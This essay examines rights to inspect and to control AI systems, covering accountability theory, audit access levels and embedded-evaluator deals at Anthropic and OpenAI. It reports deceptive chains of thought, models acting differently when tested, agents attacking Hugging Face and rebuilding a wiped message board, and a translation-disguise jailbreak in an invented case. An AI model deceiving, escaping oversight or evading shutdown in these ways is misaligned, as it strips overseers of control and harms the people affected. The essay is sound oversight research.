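# Rights to inspect and rights to control AI systems

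## Accountability and the two kinds of right

Accountability in artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who can make the companies that build and run AI systems explain their conduct, and what those companies risk if the explanation is poor. Laws, contracts and voluntary agreements support it by granting two kinds of right. A right to inspect allows its holder to obtain information about a system or its maker, by anything from reading a published report to testing the system on the company's premises, but not to change anything. A right to control allows its holder to approve, alter, restrict, suspend or withdraw the system, or to override one of its decisions.

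In this invented case, testers have the right to inspect an AI model but not to control its release. A company plans to release a new model on a Monday and has hired an outside organisation to test it. On the Thursday before, the testers find that if a user disguises a forbidden request as a translation exercise, the model writes working code for breaking into a hospital's patient records. Their contract lets them publish this finding but not delay the release. They write to the company, which promises a fix within a few weeks. On Monday, the company puts the model on sale and the testers publish their report online.

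### Actor, forum and consequences

Whether the company in this story was accountable to anyone depends on the definition of accountability, which writers on AI mostly take from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. In AI the actor is usually a developer, which builds a model, or a deployer, which uses it in a product or a decision.

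The relationship works in stages. First, the actor supplies information, such as test results or an explanation of what went wrong. In the debate that follows, the forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Then the forum passes judgment. Bovens counts a fine as a consequence, but also the embarrassment of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information without commitment.

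By this test, the testers in the story are a forum, though a weak one. They questioned the company and judged it, and bad press could hurt it. If the company had only published a safety report on its own website, addressed to nobody in particular, the test would not have been met. Bovens treats that kind of transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

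People also use "accountable" as praise, and *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from the mechanism just described. The virtue is hard to define because people disagree about the standards for it. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's count of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, between 50 and 70 bills had the word in their titles, and most hardly used it again. The mechanism is easier to check, because one can find out whether a forum exists, whether it can ask questions and whether consequences can follow.

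In *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, a Spanish reworking of an essay he published in 1999, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability into answerability, the obligation to inform and to justify, and enforcement, the capacity to punish those who violate their duties. Under answerability, a right to information goes with a duty to disclose it, and a right to an explanation goes with a duty to give one. Both answerability and enforcement failed in Nigeria's Second Republic (1979–1983), which required officials to declare their assets. The bureau responsible for checking the declarations never had enough staff to do so, and the legislature never passed the law needed to set up the tribunal that would punish violations. Bribery, embezzlement and vote-buying were soon out of control.

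A right to inspect is part of answerability. It gives the forum information and, if it includes a right to ask questions, allows debate. A right to control applies at the end, after the forum has judged the actor's conduct unfavourably. Bovens lists the forum's veto, its ability to block or amend the actor's decisions, as one of several possible consequences.

Accountability does not match the two kinds of right exactly. Bovens regards accountability as retrospective, but some of the strongest control over a product comes before release, through rules that nobody may use or sell it until someone else has approved it. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, a discussion paper for the World Bank, rejects the restriction to past conduct. He gives the example of American rule-making, where an agency must publish a new regulation, justify it by its costs and benefits and if necessary defend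 it in court, all before it takes effect. This dispute probably matters less for AI than it seems to, because by the time a developer applies for approval, its testing is already past conduct that a forum can examine. A more serious mismatch is that control can exist without accountability. A bare order directs what a company does without requiring it to explain anything, so, as Bovens says, not all control is accountability.

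He and Schedler also disagree about whether consequences are essential. Schedler compares accountability to a birthday cake, which is still recognisable with a slice missing. He is willing to discuss the truth commissions of Chile and South Africa as accountability, although they could do little more than expose crimes, and he doubts that exposure was enough for offences so grave. He calls bodies that can only issue recommendations "accountability light". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, is stricter. It requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications, and the relation fails if any of the five is absent. The testers in the story might fail on standards if nobody had agreed in advance what level of danger was unacceptable. The disagreement is partly over a word, but under the looser usage a legislator can pass a law that only requires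 publication and call it an accountability law. Under the stricter usage, the legislator also has to ask what happens to a company that publishes something alarming and carries on.

### Claims and powers

The word "right" can refer to several different legal relations, and lawyers have more precise terms for them. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these relations in the 1910s. In his scheme, a claim is one party's right that another party do something or refrain from doing it, and the other party always has a matching duty. If a regulator has a claim to a developer's test records, the developer has a duty to provide them and breaks the law by withholding them.

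A power is the ability to change someone's legal position by one's own act. An authority that may order a model's withdrawal holds a power. The developer can lawfully sell the model until the authority signs the order, which creates a duty to take the model off the market. Before then, the developer has no such duty, only what Hohfeld called a "liability", meaning exposure to having its legal position changed in this way.

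The testers had a claim to access the model under their contract. They also had a liberty to publish (Hohfeld preferred the term "privilege"), meaning that they had no duty to stay silent. They had no power over the release. A confidentiality clause would have removed the liberty but not the claim, so they would still have known about the hospital records but would have had to keep quiet about them.

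Rights to inspect are roughly claims, and rights to control are roughly powers. But an inspector who may demand documents at any time also has a power, because the company has no duty to answer a particular demand until the inspector makes it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, likewise interpret answerability as a power that others hold to put someone under a duty to respond. It is safer to distinguish the two kinds of right by what the resulting duty is about. A power of inspection lets its holder oblige a company to show or explain something, while a power of control lets its holder decide what may happen to the system.

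Legal power to do something is also different from the physical ability to do it. An engineer with the right password can shut a system down without any legal authority, and a ministry with full authority may have no means of doing so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, separates the two. Companies that provide "high-risk" systems, a legal category subject to stricter rules, must build in a stop button or something similar that the deployer's own overseers can use, but no public authority has any power over it. A separate article lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

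### Control and punishment

Suppose a regulator reads the testers' report and fines the company €10 million. The company pays, and the model keeps accepting translation exercises. The company may repair the fault to avoid a second fine, or calculate that the sales are worth more than the fines. A sanction discourages a course of action but leaves the choice with the actor, whereas a withdrawal order takes the choice away.

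*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) builds this difference into a model of accountability. The model is a chain of states, from information through debate and judgement to sanction, with a probability of moving from each state to the next. Updating the AI system is a separate state, because the paper holds that accountability should concern the future as well as the past. A process can therefore reach a sanction without leading to an update.

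Sanctions are best treated as a third category that can support either right. A fine for refusing to hand over documents supports inspection, and a fine for selling a model after its withdrawal supports control. Lists of regulatory powers tend to mix these categories. In a worked example on healthcare, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives regulators the authority to mandate retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw certification. Mandating retraining (running more training to change how a model behaves) and restricting deployment are both control. Withdrawing certification is also control if hospitals may not legally use an uncertified system, because they then have to stop using it. If the certificate is only a mark of quality, withdrawing it is a sanction, and the maker loses some reputation and perhaps some customers.

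The table sorts some common entitlements in the same way.

| Entitlement | Category | Legal form | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's test records | Inspection | Claim | None |
| Demand written answers | Inspection | Power that creates a duty to answer | None |
| Refuse approval before release | Control | Power to lift a ban, left unused | Stays off the market |
| Override one decision | Control | Authority from an employer or a law | One output changes, the system keeps running |
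| Order withdrawal | Control | Power that creates a duty to withdraw | Leaves the market |
| Impose a fine | Sanction | Power that creates a debt | None directly |

Control also brings responsibility. Schedler argues that if one person completely controls another, there is no point in holding the controlled person accountable, and the controller should answer instead. A regulator that dictated every detail of a model's release would take on much of the responsibility for the result. If the regulator only occasionally orders a stop, the developer still has much to answer for, although it seems fair to expect the regulator to explain why it did or did not use the power.

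### Who can hold the rights, and over what

Almost anyone can be a forum. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists courts, supervisory agencies, auditors, professional communities, the media and the people a system harms, and notes that they can impose different consequences. Its interviews suggest that accountability most often stalls when consequences have to be enforced.

Regulators and courts can hold all the entitlements in the table if a statute grants them. Auditors normally have only the right to inspect. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, typically against standards set in advance. Of these requirements, independence is the easiest to lose. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the cautionary example of Enron, the American energy company, which paid its auditor millions. The auditor approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed.

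Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test AI systems or review their makers' safety claims. Most resemble the testers in the story, but some are now embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. An evaluator with no legal say over a release may still influence the decision. Economists call effective influence over a decision real authority, and distinguish it from formal authority, which is the right to decide.

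A company's board of directors can usually both inspect the company's AI systems and stop them. Some theorists would object to treating the board as an accountability forum because it sits inside the organisation, but Ackerman argues that accountability between insiders is common and real. Customers have the rights they negotiate. A hospital that buys an AI system can require access to test results in the contract and can switch the system off in its own wards, but not elsewhere.

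The people an AI system affects are often the worst placed to hold anyone accountable for it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how they demand explanations and remedies, and how those in charge may comply, negotiate, deflect or refuse. Many of these demands are not claims in Hohfeld's sense, because nobody has a duty to meet them. Legislators can create that duty. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Sweden's principle of public access was the world's first law to give any citizen a right to read the state's papers. This is a right to inspect, and it gives citizens no control over what the state does next.

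Where the model is stored partly determines what any of these parties can inspect or stop. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, often many billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change its behaviour.

Many developers keep the weights private and sell hosted access. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer runs the model on its own computers and returns only the answers. The developer can change the model or cut off a user within minutes, so an order to the developer affects every user at once. Other developers publish the weights for download. Outsiders can then examine the model without permission, but an order to withdraw it does not affect the copies that people already have.

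Deployment means putting a model to use, and it often involves a second company. A bank might rent hosted access to a developer's model to build a loan assistant. If the assistant wrongly rejects an applicant, the developer may know only how the model was trained, and the bank may know only how it applied the model's answers. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Developers also deploy models to their own staff, sometimes well before any customer uses them, and a right that begins at public release does not cover that period.

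## What a right to inspect an AI system contains

The testers in the invented case could send requests to a model and publish what they found, but they could not read the company's internal test records, question its engineers or examine the model while it was still in training. A company or a legislature can grant any of these permissions without the others. Whichever grants them also has to decide when inspection begins, who chooses the questions, who pays, whether the company can end the access, and what the inspectors may publish.

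### What each kind of access reveals

The least a developer can offer is a published report. A careful reader may notice that the developer never tested for some danger, or that the report's conclusion does not follow from its results, but cannot tell whether the developer left out a bad result.

An inspector with a right to see records can check the published account against the material behind it. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, did this for part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR found that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed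 that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An inspector who relies on records sees only what somebody wrote down and handed over, and can still miss a danger that the company never looked for.

Auditors who can only send requests to a model and read its answers have black-box access. The testers in the hospital case found the translation trick this way. Such testing can prove that a fault exists but not that a model has none, because the testers may not have tried the wording that would reveal one. The argument for giving auditors more access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), written when most outside audits of the leading models relied on queries alone.

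Their paper argues for white-box access, which covers the model's weights and the internal calculations that lead to an answer. An auditor who has the weights can calculate how each small change to a request would alter the chance of a forbidden answer, make the change that raises it most, and repeat, instead of guessing which wordings might work. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on harmful examples. If the copy soon writes working attack code, the developer's safety training probably hid the ability without removing it.

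Auditors cannot tell from the weights alone why the fault arose. Casper and colleagues therefore want them to have what they call outside-the-box access, to the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. In the hospital case, the training data might contain thousands of examples in which the model refuses a plain request for attack code, and none in which the user disguises the request. The auditors would then know to test requests disguised as poems and crossword clues as well as translations.

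Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights, and a leak could not be undone. The paper proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, auditors can work through a restricted connection or on the company's premises, under a duty of confidentiality.

Changes in the technology have since made other kinds of access valuable. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually hide the raw text from users. This text may contain a plan to deceive the user even though the answer looks harmless. It may also describe the situation as a possible test, in which case the model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. But the text is not a full record of what the model computes, so a chain of thought that shows neither problem does not rule them out.

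Models also increasingly work as agents, using tools and carrying out tasks through other software called a harness. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss what the harness adds. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that outsiders may need the model's weights to reproduce someone else's test.

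Inspection can also start too late. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, as it describes in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the company's staff may have been using the model for some time. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, fears that during this period a model with unintended aims could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. It argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it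 wants to become an embedded evaluator, but others had made the argument before.

Inspectors learn from internal documents and employees whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model, and what managers do when an alarm goes off. Even unlimited access to the model would not show this. Employees can also report things that no document contains, such as a warning that a manager dismissed in a meeting. But employees can be mistaken or have grudges, so inspectors need records to check their accounts against.

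### From private pilots to published reports

Some people concluded from METR's early work that it had audited GPT-4 and Claude, but METR rejected that description in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* and called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect deployment decisions either. By Bovens's test, METR was barely a forum, because it could look at the models but could not pass judgement in public.

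By early 2026, METR could publish findings from its inspections, within limits. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The exercise covered whole companies instead of single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals that do not depend on product releases.

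METR is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use large amounts of free tokens (the units of text by which developers measure the use of their models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Free tokens are a much weaker tie than the millions that Enron paid its auditor, but an evaluator that relies on them for its everyday work still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

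An outside evaluator can lose its access, because developers have so far granted it by agreement and can decline to renew the agreement if they dislike a report.

### Anthropic's October agreement with METR

Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing that information, it lets evaluators see it and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

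Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment. EconoTimes reported that they can see and use roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can inside the company's systems. Anthropic likens them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access goes far beyond querying a model, and they have it while models are still in development. But if another part of the company kept a problem from the risk assessors, METR would probably miss it too.

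METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories that the agreement sets in advance. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them, so how much the categories protect METR depends on how strictly Anthropic reads them.

METR's transparency policy calls for a right to comment on redactions, which would let METR tell readers that a company has removed something and whether a finding depends on it. Readers need to know when a conclusion rests on hidden evidence so that they can decide how far to trust the evaluator.

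Anthropic also says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

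### What METR reported in November

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

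The main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was unsure of both numbers and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

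Readers can follow only part of the reasoning. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR had other evidence to narrow this range, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

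The October terms do not seem to have governed this assessment, which METR began nine weeks before Anthropic announced them. The report's opening notice also gives Anthropic the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a list of set categories. The heavy redactions are therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic will apply the October categories. METR had the right to comment on redactions and used it to tell the public how much was missing. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for access, although Brinsa reports that it gave METR more than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

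The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and, as Brinsa recounts, called it plausible that it had passed that figure. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Testing the model could not have revealed the difference between the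 two versions of the report, because finding it required reading both.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Five days after the reports came out, Anthropic declared in its amended S-1 filing (November 2026), the document in which an American company registers shares for sale to the public, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if a company observes or expects such a speed-up, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models. METR's review may have contributed, but Anthropic gave a different reason, and a company about to sell shares has its own grounds for disclosing such information.

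Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report, including the missing evidence. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter under the same title, answered the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's choice to let METR see the evidence gave Parliament no right to see it.

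### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set each of four organisations a different task (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
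|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, no fee, a public report |
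| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second study, of the company's monitoring. The choice of a single training run shows that a company can decide much of what an evaluator will find even when the evaluator chooses its own methods. METR can look for any misbehaviour in that run, but it would miss a fault that arose in a different one.

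Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, detailed the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, selected internal evaluations, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

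Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish anything about the models OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that one of these models deceived the company's engineers, the committee would read about it in the unredacted report, but the finding would not be made public. By Apollo's argument, such models are among those that most need outside scrutiny.

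Apollo's redaction terms with OpenAI resemble those of METR's work at Anthropic between August and October more than Anthropic's later promise of set categories for redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo also obtained a further protection, that OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because the finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

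Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An outside specialist who helps a company find and repair faults may make its models safer, but this work is closer to consulting than to inspection on the public's behalf.

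The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

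### Employees as a source of information

An evaluator with access to files still has to know which ones to ask for, and employees can tell the evaluator. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. She complained that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

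Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

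The rule on publication has a sensible purpose, because a casual remark may be wrong. The rule on approved employees is harder to defend, because an engineer with a concern must expect the company to hear about the conversation before it has properly begun. This may deter the engineers who have the most to report.

They also had in mind a recent case at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.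 Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed. A company may legitimately discipline someone who passes on secrets without permission, but a researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator may reasonably think he has permission. Whichever side is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less.

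## What a right to control an AI system contains

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can warn that a model is dangerous. But in October 2026 *Who Can Say No?* found no leading developer that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop a model. A law or contract creating this power would have to specify what its holder could do, because an order to repair a model is very different from an order to destroy it.

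### Seven powers

Suppose a regulator had learned in time that the model in the hospital case would write attack code for anyone who called the request a translation exercise. With the power to approve models before release, the regulator could have kept the model off the market. With the power to set conditions, it could have limited sales to customers whose identity the company had checked. It could also have required a change, such as training the model to refuse disguised requests. After release, someone with the power to override the model could have cancelled a single answer before the user received it. A suspension would have taken the model offline for a limited time, and a withdrawal would have taken it off the market indefinitely. A deletion order would have required the company to destroy the weights.

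The table gives typical terms for each power, though a particular statute or contract may set others.

| Power | Usual trigger | Duration | Who bears the cost | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before release | The developer applies | Until the authority consents | The developer, and customers who wait | The developer can challenge a refusal |
| Set conditions | A release or a new contract | As long as the permission or contract | Whoever has to comply | Negotiation beforehand, a court afterwards |
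| Require a change | A fault that the developer can repair | Until the repair passes a check | The developer | Usually possible, often about whether the repair is feasible |
| Override one output | A wrong or doubtful output | One case | The overseer, and anyone who loses by the new decision | The person affected may ask for a review |
| Suspend | Suspected serious danger | Hours to months | The developer and its customers | Often only after the suspension begins |
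| Withdraw | A finding of danger or illegality | Until the authority allows a return | The developer and its customers | Usually possible, sometimes before the order takes effect |
| Delete | Unlawful training data, or danger in keeping the weights | Permanent | The developer | Of little use after deletion |

An authority with a power of approval can keep a product off the market by doing nothing, whereas one with a power to suspend must act to stop its sale. If both are short of staff, slow approvals hurt the developer and the people waiting for the product, while slow suspensions hurt the people it injures.

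A suspension is easier to justify on weak evidence than a withdrawal, because a mistake that lasts only a short time does less harm. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, follows this principle in proposing time limits on suspending the software that runs power grids, heating and traffic lights. The engineer on duty could pause an algorithm for up to four hours if there was an immediate danger. A municipal official could pause it for up to 72 hours if, for example, it treated some residents much worse than others. A civic board that includes community representatives could pause it for up to 30 days, but would have to notify the public and require a plan for reducing the harm.

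A company that wins an appeal against a withdrawal can put its model back on sale. If it has already deleted the weights, it has to train the model again, which may be very expensive. Deletion also destroys evidence that inspectors may need to find out what went wrong. A court would therefore be sensible to hear the appeal before any deletion and have the company store the weights securely in the meantime.

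### Blocking and directing

A veto lets its holder block what someone else proposes, while a power to direct lets its holder decide what happens instead. If the regulator vetoes the release of the hospital model, the company can add a filter that screens requests, retrain the model or abandon it. A regulator with a power to direct could order the company to retrain the model.

A regulator needs less knowledge to veto a model than to direct its repair, because for a veto it only has to recognise that the model is unsafe. To direct the repair, it has to know which repair will work, and it shares the blame if the retrained model starts refusing legitimate questions from nurses. A regulator with only a veto can still in effect order retraining by rejecting every other proposal. A regulator that orders a change can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying the result and leaving the method to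 the company, which knows the model better.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition taken from earlier writing on company boards. A veto is not enough to initiate action. The paper also reserves the word for operational measures before or during a system's use, so it would class a regulator's withdrawal order as oversight. The legal sense of control used here is broader, but the paper's distinction is useful because an order prevents nothing until somebody carries it out.

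### What a power needs in order to work

Someone has to be able to carry out an order to control an AI system, and in many companies it is unclear who. Adobe's head of AI and data governance argues in *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that ethics officers and responsible-AI teams can usually raise a problem but cannot stop a model. That decision generally belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products. Adobe's steering committee reports to the company's trust and security organisation instead of the product team. This account is one executive's impression, not a survey, but the conflict of interest it describes is plausible.

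The person who stops a system also needs protection. *Who Can Say No?* cites Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord that halts the production line and nobody may punish them for it. It also recommends that organisations test their ability to stop a system under independent observation, because a power that nobody has used or tested is unproven.

An AI system has to be stoppable for anyone to control it. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, by Grote, Parker and Crowston, cites the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which the pilots were responsible for the aircraft but could not override its flawed software. According to the paper, control requires both influence over a situation and enough understanding to predict what an intervention will do.

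After a stop there has to be a safe state to fall back to. Switching off a city's traffic lights would be dangerous, so Mushkani would have them return to a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. He also simulated a day on which a power company has to cut supply. The trigger for an override was a disparity ratio,

D = (unserved energy ÷ demand, for protected customers) ÷ (unserved energy ÷ demand, for everyone else),

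where the protected customers have medical or accessibility needs. With an illustrative threshold of 1.2, the override begins when these customers lose a share of their demand at least 20 per cent larger than everyone else's.

The original controller, which minimised cost, cut 76.5 megawatt-hours in total, of which protected customers lost 49.7, and the ratio was 5.61. Under the fallback, which shared out the cuts with a cap on inequality, protected customers lost 14.2 megawatt-hours and the ratio fell to 0.69. The total stayed the same, so the loss to other customers rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours. Even a good fallback can move the harm from a decision to other people instead of removing it. The data were synthetic and the software applied the fallback when a threshold was crossed, so the simulation did not test whether a hurried official would have used the power well.

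Finally, the stop has to come early enough to make a difference. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, before the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Their authority to stop the agents was of little use in between, because they did not know the extent of the unauthorised activity.

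### Four systems to stop

A hosted model is the easiest kind to stop, and the developer can return customers to an earlier version if it has kept one ready. But an order to stop the model has to name every use it covers. If the order only bans sales, the developer's own staff can go on running the model, perhaps to help train its successor. Customers also need a substitute. Without one, a hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' notes may have to go back to writing the summaries by hand, although it did nothing wrong.

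If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own file and publish a repaired version. But it cannot make anyone install the repair, so the authority would have to find everyone who has a copy. It could find a hospital or a company that openly offers the model to customers, but probably not a criminal running the model at home. An authority worried about such a model therefore has to use most of its power before the release.

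Some developers supply a model through several cloud companies, which may run it on their own computers. An order to the developer may then leave those copies running, so the authority also needs to reach each cloud company. The companies may shut down or repair the model at different times. The model has not stopped until every company has shut it down, and before then customers may be able to switch to one that still runs it.

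An agent can be hard to stop safely in the middle of a task. If a hospital stops an agent that is moving patients' records from an old database to a new one, some records may be in neither. The safe option might be to let the agent finish the current record and then pause, or to restore the old database from a backup. Stopping the model also does not recall the emails it has sent or end the programs it has started, so the hospital has to revoke the agent's passwords and shut those programs down too. Developers cannot guarantee that a model will obey an instruction to stop, so a dependable stop has to work from outside the model.

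OpenAI first tried to contain its agents by rebuilding the service they had been using and wiping the message board on which they communicated, but when testing resumed the agents built a new board within days. Many other organisations do not know which agents they have. In a 2026 survey cited by *Who Can Say No?*, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, and only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, so the figures are rough. The paper recommends that every agent have a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it, so that forgotten agents do not keep running.

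### The human overseer

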